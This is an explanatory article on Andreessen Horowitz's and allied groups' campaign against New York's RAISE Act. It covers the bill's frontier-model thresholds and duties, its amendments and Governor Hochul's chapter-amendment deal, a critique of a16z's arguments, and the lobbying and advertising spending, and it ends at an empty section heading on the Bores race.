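# Andreessen Horowitz's Campaign Against New York's RAISE Act

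## The RAISE Act and the governor's power to renegotiate it

In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and groups it funds campaigned against the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a New York bill on the safety practices of the largest AI developers. The legislature passed the bill anyway on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, largely modeled on SB 53, a transparency law California had adopted that September.

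Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in California in 2009. It invests in young technology companies, and its AI investments have included OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral, along with many smaller companies that build products on other companies' models. Collin McCune heads its government affairs and Matt Perault its AI policy. In public the firm speaks for what it calls Little Tech, meaning startups and small developers rather than the largest technology companies, so it matters which developers the bill covered.

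### What the bill required

The version that passed was S6953-B, the last print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It imposed duties only on "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. Universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research.

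A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A model had to meet both thresholds, although the AI-written summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) joins them with "or". The cost covered only the final training run, at published cloud prices, and excluded failed experiments and salaries. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 10^25 operations, a tenth of the operations threshold, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article.

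A model could also qualify through knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that the smaller model gains similar abilities. Developers use distillation to make cheap versions of their flagship models, and OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains. Under the bill, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

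That clause would not have covered most startups. A company that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have made a frontier model, but it would have been $94 million short of being a large developer and would have had no obligations under the act. MultiState expected the bill to cover, more or less, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the bill's Assembly sponsor for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The RAISE Act*, guessed that the number of companies covered would be in the high single digits or low double digits. a16z has invested in two of the five companies MultiState named, OpenAI and xAI.

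The bill applied to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, wherever the developer had its offices. Few large developers would give up New York customers to avoid it.

Everything else in the bill depended on the term "critical harm", which meant a disaster that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion or more in damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a person misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better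 design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place a written "safety and security protocol" describing how it would reduce the risk of critical harm, protect the model against theft and misuse, and test for dangerous abilities, including whether the model could escape its developer's control. The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish it, with redactions for such things as trade secrets, and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which could ask to see nearly all of the redacted text. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and review the protocol every year. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of its model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance,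 so these duties also applied to powerful models put to work only in-house.

Most of the bill's requirements were demanding paperwork, but one short provision barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment would pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". MultiState described this as a ban on releasing models that the developer itself judges too risky, but the text does not make the ban depend on the developer's judgment. The attorney general could have argued that a developer who sincerely thought its model safe had still broken the law. Since the bill did not define "unreasonable", a court would have had to decide what the word meant for a technology with almost no case law.

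Developers also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Critical harm counted as an incident. So did theft or escape of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), unauthorized use, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

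The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million after that. Private citizens could not sue under the act. The penalties applied to breaches of the duties above, so a company that never published a protocol could have owed millions even if nobody was hurt. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) wrongly presents them as following when a model causes mass death or great economic damage.

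### Drafts, concessions and votes

Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the Assembly, wrote the bill. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for almost a decade, about half of it at the data company Palantir. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. Gounardes (2025) argued for the bill in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, saying that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to, so a company under competitive pressure could cut corners.

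The companies saw the bill months before the public did. Bores told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024. A month later, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that a16z had also opposed. The developers sent back marked-up copies of Bores's first draft and of another version he sent in December. He published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

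Nearly all the amendments favored the developers. The table compares the New York State Senate's first print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March, with the version that passed.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly, by an independent third party | None |
| Employees who report risks | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
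| Before training a first qualifying model | Newcomers had to publish a safety protocol | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Distilled models | Frontier models at any cost | Frontier models only above $5 million in compute |
| Misuse by another person | Counted if the developer made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" | Counted only if a substantial factor, foreseeable and reasonably preventable |

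The change in penalties benefited the biggest developers most. The two formulas give the same figures for a company that has spent $200 million on training, but for one that has spent $1 billion, the March version allowed a first penalty of $50 million, five times the final cap.

Audits and employee protections were still in the New York State Senate's intermediate print of 3 June but were gone from the amended bill of 9 June, three days before the vote. According to MultiState, Bores said the employee section was dropped because New York labor law already covered most of the same conduct. The audits had drawn complaints about cost and effectiveness, though in the week after the vote an expert group convened by California's governor recommended third-party assessment of this kind. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, reported intense last-minute lobbying by "billionaire-backed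 tech companies" but did not tie any deletion to any company. a16z's part in these changes, if any, is unknown.

On 12 June the Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk (2025). The Assembly took up the Senate's bill in place of its own and passed it the same day. The bill had sponsors from both parties, including the Republican senators George Borrello and Tony Palumbo. *A 6453* (2025), on the bill tracker Plural, lists 48 sponsors for the Assembly version.

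The next day, Bores wrote on X that a16z had been calling legislators to rally opposition, according to National Law Review. Bores, the bill's sponsor, was describing an opponent and gave no names or numbers, but his claim concerns the firm itself rather than a group it funds. Meanwhile, Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, was urging Hochul to veto the bill.

### From passage to signature

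Article IV of New York's constitution, as reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014), gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill once the legislature presents it. If she does neither while the legislature is in session, the bill becomes law. If she vetoes it, two thirds of each house can override her.

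But the constitution sets no date for presenting the bill, so months can pass before the governor receives it. The legislature passes more than 800 bills in a typical year, most of them before the session winds down in June, and by long custom it sends each one only when the governor's office asks for it. *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, explains how the legislature's own rules allow this. A bill that passes the Senate first must go to the governor within 45 days unless its sponsor asks to hold it, and sponsors typically ask to hold it until the governor is ready. This rule applied to the RAISE Act, which passed the Senate first.

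The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) notes that legislative leaders could insist on their own schedule. They seldom have much reason to, because forcing an early decision on a bill that the governor's lawyers are still reviewing makes a veto more likely.

While a bill waits, the governor's staff hears from its supporters and opponents. Simple bills tend to reach the governor first and contentious ones last, sometimes on New Year's Eve. In 2023, Hochul let a bill banning non-compete agreements wait from June until 22 December, then called for it and vetoed it. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December 2025, according to Plural's *S 6953* (2025), 180 days after it passed. She signed it on 19 December, one day before her deadline.

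Besides signing or vetoing a bill, the governor can send legislators a redline, a copy of the bill marked with her deletions and insertions. A redline has no legal force. It is an opening offer, with a veto as the unspoken alternative. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen Hochul's redline, that she had crossed out the entire RAISE Act and replaced it with text nearly identical to California's SB 53.

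If the two sides reach a deal, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature later passes a separate bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the new law as agreed. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a made-up example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes this but does not want the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs in exchange for a promise to raise the limit to $12,000 the next session. The limit is $2,000 until the second bill becomes law.

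Nothing obliges the legislature to keep this informal promise, but Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that has failed. Most pass between January and March. As passed, the RAISE Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, so a prompt amendment could replace its terms before any developer had to comply with them.

This procedure was close to ideal for the opponents who had lost in June. To stop the bill in the legislature, they would have had to publicly turn a majority in at least one house against a measure that passed the Senate with a single vote against. After 12 June, they had six months to persuade one official, the governor. Chapter amendments are negotiated in private, and the public usually sees the new text only when the amending bill appears, after the signing. Opponents did not need a veto, since a governor can gut a bill this way and still take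 credit for signing it. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven by MultiState's count.

She could not rewrite the bill alone, though, because a chapter amendment needs the agreement of both houses, and a bill's sponsors usually take part in the talks. Bores spoke of the process without alarm that autumn, telling Tech Brew that it spared the governor "a binary choice of signing or vetoing". But if the sponsors refused her terms, they might end up with no law at all. The Senate had passed the bill by far more than the two thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly would have had to vote for an override too, and legislators would have had to defy a governor of their own party.

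Industry lobbyists pressed Hochul to remove the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and she agreed, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). The public radio report does not name the lobbyists or their clients.

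## The firm's arguments and the claim that the bill copied SB 1047

The ban on deploying unreasonably risky models had a precursor in SB 1047, the California bill that a16z fought in 2024. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, was a particularly forceful opponent among venture capitalists (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). a16z (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would hinder innovation and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". An early version would have required developers to certify, before training, that a model would not enable hazardous capabilities. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, a16z warned that misleading a new state agency about a model could lead to jail for perjury.

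The text of SB 1047 kept changing, and Casado complained on Aarthi and Sriram's *SB 1047 passes the CA house we discuss* that it was "a moving target". Amendments in August 2024 removed the perjury clause and the agency, though a smaller board remained. a16z still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### How much of SB 1047 was in the New York bill

Several people described the RAISE Act as a repeat of SB 1047. MIT Technology Review described an early draft as an attempt to revive ideas from the failed California bill. Alessi's op-ed *New York needs balance in AI* called SB 1047 the bill "on which New York's RAISE Act is based". A week after the vote, Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* said that "the RAISE Act is the new SB 1047", though it was referring to how much lobbying to expect.

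No known first-hand record, however, shows a16z's government affairs staff calling the bill a copy. Perault discussed the bill at length with Nathan Labenz in a mid-2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, without comparing it to SB 1047. Anjney Midha, a general partner, wrote in June 2025 that it was "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill". But Midha was an investor, not a member of the policy staff, and did not accuse anyone of copying in that remark.

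Whoever made the claim, the texts can settle it. The table compares the two bills as each legislature passed them.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Same |
| Modified models | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million in compute | Distilled with over $5 million in compute |
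| Critical harm | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from autonomous crimes; comparable harms | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons or autonomous crimes |
| Safety plan | Before training | Before deployment |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No provision |
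| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Employees who report risks | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| What the attorney general could recover | Penalties and damages, including punitive damages | Penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million |

The RAISE Act was plainly descended from SB 1047. Both bills used nearly identical wording to provide that an AI model's conduct could be a source of critical harm if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". New York's penalty caps also match California's percentage-based caps for a $100 million model, the cheapest that either bill's main threshold covered.

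The March 2025 version was even closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's first print included audits, employee protections and percentage penalties, which legislators later removed. It also had the same clause as SB 1047 directing courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid liability. "Based on SB 1047" is therefore a fair description of the bill Bores introduced. By June, legislators had removed so much that "copy" would be wrong, and no version required a shutdown switch. National Law Review called the New York approach more focused.

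The New York bill was less likely than SB 1047 to cover companies that modify other people's models. Under SB 1047, a company that spent enough on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, became the developer of a new covered model. The New York bill had no such rule, and its rule for distillation applied only to companies that also met the $100 million total.

New York's bill was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, while New York's bill required neither.

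Newsom's veto is also awkward to cite in defense of small companies, because one of his main complaints was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Fixing that would have meant regulating more startups.

### Regulating use instead of development

Perault mainly argued that lawmakers should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. He told Labenz that governments mostly let people write software freely and go after those whose software does harm. He said this approach would leave legislators plenty to do, such as hiring investigators who understand the technology and closing gaps in existing law. He doubted that publishing a safety protocol would prevent many incidents.

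Labenz replied that punishment comes too late for some harms, such as a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic and kills ten million people. Perault answered that society had not clamped down on virus research after COVID-19, because it also helps fight viruses.

The comparison does not help him much. US law already restricts who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and how they must store them. In May 2025, President Trump also ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or deadly. Governments regulate this work before anyone gets hurt because the possible harm is so large. The RAISE Act dealt only with disasters for the same reason. Prosecutors may be unable to punish someone who uses AI to build a biological weapon, because that person may be dead, abroad or impossible to identify.

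Perault's doubts about paperwork are harder to dismiss. Neither he nor the sponsors had good evidence on whether published protocols prevent accidents. But the bill also required safeguards and banned unreasonably risky deployments, so a company could not satisfy it with documents alone.

Both men also assumed that the bill regulated development, which for the most part it did not. Its duties began at deployment, so a developer could have trained and tested any model without a protocol as long as it did not deploy it.

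Perault argued that many transparency mandates probably violate the First Amendment, because courts are wary of laws that force companies to make controversial or speculative statements. He proposed a short fact sheet for each model, with items such as the date its training data ends. That date would help users judge whether a model knows about recent events, but the attorney general could not learn from such a sheet whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The First Amendment argument may still have force against a duty to publish forecasts of catastrophe, though less against a duty to report confidentially that someone has stolen a model.

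### The cost to startups

AIN, the a16z-backed coalition, warned in a June 2025 memo that the RAISE Act and other AI bills "go far beyond targeted oversight", according to City & State New York (2025). Its main complaint was that startups would face the same burdens as the largest companies. Perault raised nearly the opposite concern when Labenz suggested that the bill would apply to perhaps ten companies. He replied that this was "the thing we fear most", because it meant accepting a market in which only a few companies could build the most advanced models.

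These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a law that burdens only the largest companies should, if anything, help their smaller rivals. Perault argued that startups hope to become large themselves, and he wanted a founder and five engineers to be able to aim for the frontier without a regulatory hurdle. But the requirements would have applied only after a company had spent more than $100 million on computing, and by then it could afford to write a safety plan.

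Perault preferred a threshold based on revenue, since a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can pay for compliance. A revenue test would have exempted a company that did large training runs without earning revenue, however dangerous its models became. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be such a company. a16z was among the investors who put $1 billion into it in 2024.

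The American Innovators Network went further than Perault. On *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page that urged readers to ask Hochul for a veto, the group stated that the $100 million accumulated over a company's whole life and included all its research. It concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered."

AIN was right that the total never reset, but wrong about the rest. In the New York State Senate's final print, the total included only the cost of final training runs that produced frontier models, not the cost of research. The March version had referred more loosely to computing "used in training a model", which left some room for AIN's reading, but that was no longer the version before Hochul.

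A startup might spend $8 million a year on computing and train its own models from scratch. Even a model that used a whole year's budget would cost $92 million too little to be a frontier model. After 13 years the startup would have spent $104 million, but its total under the act would stay at zero for as long as it kept spending this way.

Distillation could change the answer if the startup put its entire $8 million each year into a single final run that distilled another company's frontier model, and the result had similar abilities, as the definition required. Since the run would cost more than $5 million, the new model would be a frontier model and the $8 million would count. The total would reach $96 million after 12 years and $104 million after 13, when the startup would become a large developer. If it spent half its budget on experiments instead, the final run would cost only $4 million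 and the total would be zero.

Perault's own example has the same flaw. He told Labenz that a startup building many $25 million models would cross the bill's threshold. It would never do so by training them from scratch. If it distilled them all from frontier models, it would cross with the fifth, because the first four would total exactly $100 million and the bill required more than that. Perault also passed on a colleague's remark that "every model costs $100 million to build", which is hard to reconcile with startups building several for $25 million each.

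In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used a forecast by OpenAI's o3-pro model to suggest that the distillation clause might cover about six companies by 2029 besides the frontier laboratories. He named Cohere, Databricks and Perplexity as candidates, all of which were already worth billions of dollars. An AI model's forecast is weak evidence, but AIN named no startup that the bill would cover.

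AIN also warned of "external review", although legislators had removed the outside audit before the vote.

### Open-source developers

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and a16z's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, argued that the bill would be especially hard on developers who release their models openly. They wrote that proposals like New York's would bind all developers of open-source models, wherever they were based. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot keep it out of New York, so a Seattle company that had never done business in the state could still come under the act.

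The RAISE Act imposed no duties on small open-source developers, wherever people used their models. Perault and Ramaswamy also imagined a New York plaintiff blocking the release of an open model, but private plaintiffs could not sue under the act.

The objection is much stronger for a company the size of Meta. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little further training. The bill required developers to test whether modification would increase the risk of critical harm. If a model was capable enough, its developer might have found that releasing it openly posed an unreasonable risk, and would then have had to keep it closed.

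The bill could have hurt startups indirectly, because many of them build on open models that larger companies pay to train. Whether that is a good reason to oppose the bill depends on how dangerous one expects those models to become. Usefulness to startups would be a poor argument for releasing an open model that could help someone kill 100 people.

### The constitutional argument

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long read this as also implying a limit on state laws, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that the RAISE Act risked exceeding it. They said such laws "might raise questions" and accepted that the doctrine's boundaries are unclear.

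A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, but the RAISE Act treated both alike, so the more relevant rule is Pike balancing, from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. A court weighs the burden a law puts on interstate commerce against its benefits inside the state, and strikes the law down if the burden is clearly excessive.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork Californians eat, so most of the cost fell outside California. The Court upheld the law anyway, five to four. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there.

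Perault and Ramaswamy correctly note that six justices wanted to keep some form of Pike balancing, but they overstate the dissent when they write that the four dissenters would have invalidated the pork law. The dissenters would have sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim. All nine justices rejected the producers' separate request for a near-automatic rule against state laws that control business elsewhere.

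Perault and Ramaswamy tried to distinguish AI developers from pig farmers. They argued that an open-source developer cannot leave the New York market, that no company can write a safety protocol for New York alone, and that there is "simply no price to raise" because the leading chatbots have free versions.

The first difference is real, and a court might take it seriously. The second is weaker because Ross did not guarantee every business a cheap way to separate its operations. The third leaves out the paid subscriptions and business contracts that the same companies sell. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that judges might treat free access as merely a preferred way of doing business, which Ross does not protect.

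They are least convincing on the bill's benefits. They wrote that the RAISE Act did not contain "a single provision" that strengthened protection against unsafe or harmful AI, and that a malicious developer could comply by doing the paperwork. But they had already quoted the bill's requirement of "appropriate safeguards", and they later warned that its ban on risky deployments could keep a model off the market, which would make the bill more than paperwork.

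They were also wrong about the bill's history. They wrote that legislators had amended it within months to account for distillation, and offered this as evidence that AI laws go out of date quickly. But the version introduced in March already covered distilled models regardless of cost, and the amendment exempted the cheaper ones.

A Pike challenge needs evidence of cost, and their essay doesn't estimate what the RAISE Act would cost. Its most striking figure, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year, comes from a legislative analysis of AB 1018, a California bill on discrimination by automated systems. They also cite a study in which Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. But that law applies to companies of every size, so the study offers little evidence about a law that exempts small ones.

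### Jack Clark's objections

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, criticized it in June 2025, separately from a16z's campaign. He thought key definitions, particularly "safety incident", were too broad or unclear, and that a 72-hour deadline would produce needless reports. He was also concerned that developers might get no chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state acted. He warned that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies".

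Bores answered that the last claim repeated a falsehood lobbyists were spreading, since the bill applied only to companies with more than $100 million in training costs. He said that courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations and that financial companies already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He rejected guaranteeing companies a chance to fix violations before being penalized because, he said, it would leave the attorney general with no real power.

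Bores was more convincing about small companies. The bill tied fines to the severity of the violation, though it set no lower cap for minor ones. Clark's complaint about vague definitions was sounder. Reasonable engineers could disagree about when a failed safety control gives "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, and a cautious company with three days to report would probably report too much.

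Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had just agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI when, in August, the sponsors presented this as proof that the RAISE Act was feasible (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*). It was reasonable evidence that the largest developers, the ones the bill covered, could manage safety rules of this kind.

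## Lobbying contracts, advertising and election spending

a16z itself paid a lobbying firm $50,000 to work on the RAISE Act. AIN, the coalition it backs, put about six times as much into fighting the RAISE Act and other New York AI bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that a16z helps fund, spent about $8 million trying to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Different groups of donors supplied these sums, and the money bought different things, so adding them together would not give the cost of the firm's campaign against the bill.

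### What lobbyists in New York must disclose

Lobbyists in New York report to the state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government every two months. They must disclose whom they lobbied, on what subject and how much they spent, according to *Lobbyist Bi-Monthly Reports* (2023), the state's description of the data. They must file even for periods in which they did nothing. Anyone who looks up a contract can therefore find the client, the lobbying firm, the fee and the bill numbers.

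Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don’t Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) explains that lobbyists in New York do not have to disclose their position on a bill. Lobbyists for and against the RAISE Act could therefore file identical disclosures. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require lobbyists to state a position, and a bill before New York's legislature would do the same. This gap hardly matters for a16z, since its staff publicly criticized the RAISE Act.

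In January and February 2026, a16z paid the lobbying firm Patrick B. Jenkins & Associates $20,000 to work on AI issues and at least five bills, according to a July 2026 profile of Marc Andreessen by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence on government. Two of the five, A9449 and S8828, set transparency and safety requirements for AI developers. Their subject and timing suggest that they are the Assembly and Senate versions of the RAISE Act's chapter amendment. The others dealt with labeling AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and chatbots for minors. Because one fee covered all of this work, readers can't tell from the amount how much the lobbyists did on each bill.

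Coalitions can also make funding hard to trace, because the client's name may not show who is paying. New York's lobbying statute, as published by the New York State Senate, partly addresses this. A group that lobbies on its own behalf must name its larger funders if it has spent more than $15,000 on lobbying in a year and New York lobbying makes up at least 3% of its total spending. A national group that spends enough elsewhere could stay below the 3% threshold.

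### The firm's own lobbying

The $50,000 for the RAISE Act also went to Patrick B. Jenkins & Associates. The Revolving Door Project gives no dates for the payment and attributes all of it to this bill. If the contract also covered other bills, as the 2026 contract did, less than $50,000 would have been spent on the RAISE Act.

According to the same profile, which gives no sum, a16z also lobbied on the bill on its own behalf, presumably through its own staff. This fits Bores's complaint in June 2025 that the firm was calling legislators. Bores later told Transformer that some groups had declined to comment on his early drafts and then spent heavily to kill the bill. He singled out "venture capital groups in California" but did not name a16z, and he could have meant other firms. The startup investor Y Combinator joined a16z in backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's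 *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he and Bores felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the chapter amendment, and that a16z and industry groups took turns publishing material that disparaged the bill.

By the firm's standards, $50,000 is not much. The Revolving Door Project found that a16z paid one California firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to lobby against SB 1047. In Washington, a16z reported spending $1.49 million on lobbying in 2025 by late August, after $1.8 million in all of 2024 (Alamalhodaei, 2025, *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*). It spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying from 2023 through 2025, or about $40,000 a week, though that total covered cryptocurrency and other subjects as well as AI.

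### AIN's campaign

AIN began its New York campaign with the June 2025 memo to legislators. It planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The campaign opposed the RAISE Act and two other bills from the beginning. The New York Artificial Intelligence Act would impose ethics, transparency and reporting duties on AI developers, and the other bill would make developers disclose their training data.

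The memo did not always distinguish between the three bills. It warned that teachers and domestic violence organizations could face legal trouble for using AI, and that students could face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. None of them was close to the RAISE Act's spending threshold. The American Innovators Network's petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, likewise names only one bill in its title but asks readers to oppose all three.

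Transformer examined AIN's lobbying disclosures and advertising records in October 2025. The table sets out its figures.

| AIN's spending | Amount | Period | Bills | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying contracts | Over $250,000 | 2025 | Not broken down by bill | – |
| Google ads | Almost $60,000 | Late June to early October | RAISE Act | Over 6 million |
| Facebook ads | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | June to early August | RAISE Act and others | About 2 million |

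One contract was with J Strategies, a lobbying firm that offered "hyperlocal activation services". The firm would recruit New Yorkers to "champion responsible AI" and organize "grassroots mobilization" through social media, online petitions and community outreach. Critics call this kind of work astroturfing because a paid consultant organizes what is meant to look like spontaneous local concern. The contract describes planned work, and Transformer did not report how many people J Strategies recruited or what they did.

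The Google ads cost about a cent per showing and the Facebook ads about three cents, but one person may have seen the same ad dozens of times. Some of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter for readers to send to the governor's office. AIN also advertised on X, which does not publish what advertisers spend.

Transformer concluded that AIN had put "at least $300,000" into fighting AI regulation in New York that year, but it did not show how it calculated the figure. The contracts and ads add up to between $365,000 and $380,000. Transformer may have been allowing for overlap, since a lobbying contract can include money for advertising, which would then be counted twice. If the contracts had paid for every ad, the total could have been as low as $250,000. But the count left out the ads on X and stopped in early October, more than two months before Hochul signed the bill.

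The total, whatever its exact amount, is not what a16z spent on the RAISE Act, because AIN has other members and was fighting at least two other bills. Neither City & State nor Transformer reported how much of AIN's money came from a16z. The contracts covered lobbying across the state, and Transformer tied only the roughly $60,000 for Google ads to the RAISE Act alone. AIN did not answer Transformer's questions.

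David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported on 11 December that the American Innovators Network was texting New Yorkers to urge them to oppose the RAISE Act. Gounardes remembered the messages as claiming that the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". The network had been collecting phone numbers on its web page calling for a veto, where people who signed up agreed to receive automated calls and texts. It is unclear how many messages it sent, or whether they went only to people who had signed up.

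The American Innovators Network (AIN) did not get the veto it wanted. After the signing, its executive director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", but she still objected that small developers would have to deal with a growing patchwork of state laws.

### What other opponents spent

Much of the opposition was independent of AIN. NetChoice, a technology trade association, lobbied the legislature without success and then turned to Hochul, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that the Revolving Door Project lists as a partner of a16z, did the same, writing to Hochul that the bill had no clear policy rationale.

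Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act would have covered both companies. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July, the month after the legislature voted, according to a companion report, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

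The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, started its own advertising on 23 November, less than a month before the signing. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) found from Meta's advertising records that the alliance probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on Meta's platforms and that the ads may have reached more than two million people. Field also asked several of the alliance's university members, which include New York University and Cornell, whether they knew about the ads, but none had answered by the time the article appeared.

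All of the known sums were modest by Albany standards. Clients spent a record $384.8 million on lobbying state and local government in New York in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year*. The tenth-biggest spender, a real estate developer, paid $1.8 million, and no AI company or AI coalition made the top ten. Homeowners for Financial Empowerment, a coalition backed by Airbnb, spent $2.3 million, mainly on New York City's short-term rental rules. That is more than seven times Transformer's minimum figure for AIN.

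### Fundraisers for Hochul

Both sides also raised money for Governor Hochul, who was running for reelection in November 2026, while she was deciding what to do with the bill. On 3 October 2025, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant, where the guests included AI experts and software engineers. It raised nearly $250,000, according to a New York Times report relayed by the San Francisco Public Press.

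Opponents of the bill also held fundraisers for Hochul. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor who had opposed the bill for months, helped her raise money in San Francisco, as did Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC. Dayen also reported recent fundraisers by Conway and Tech:NYC. Neither Dayen nor the San Francisco Public Press says how much these events raised or names a16z as a host.

Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much money as possible from both sides. They may be right, but the delay is weak evidence, because New York governors routinely leave contentious bills until December.

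### Leading the Future and the Bores race

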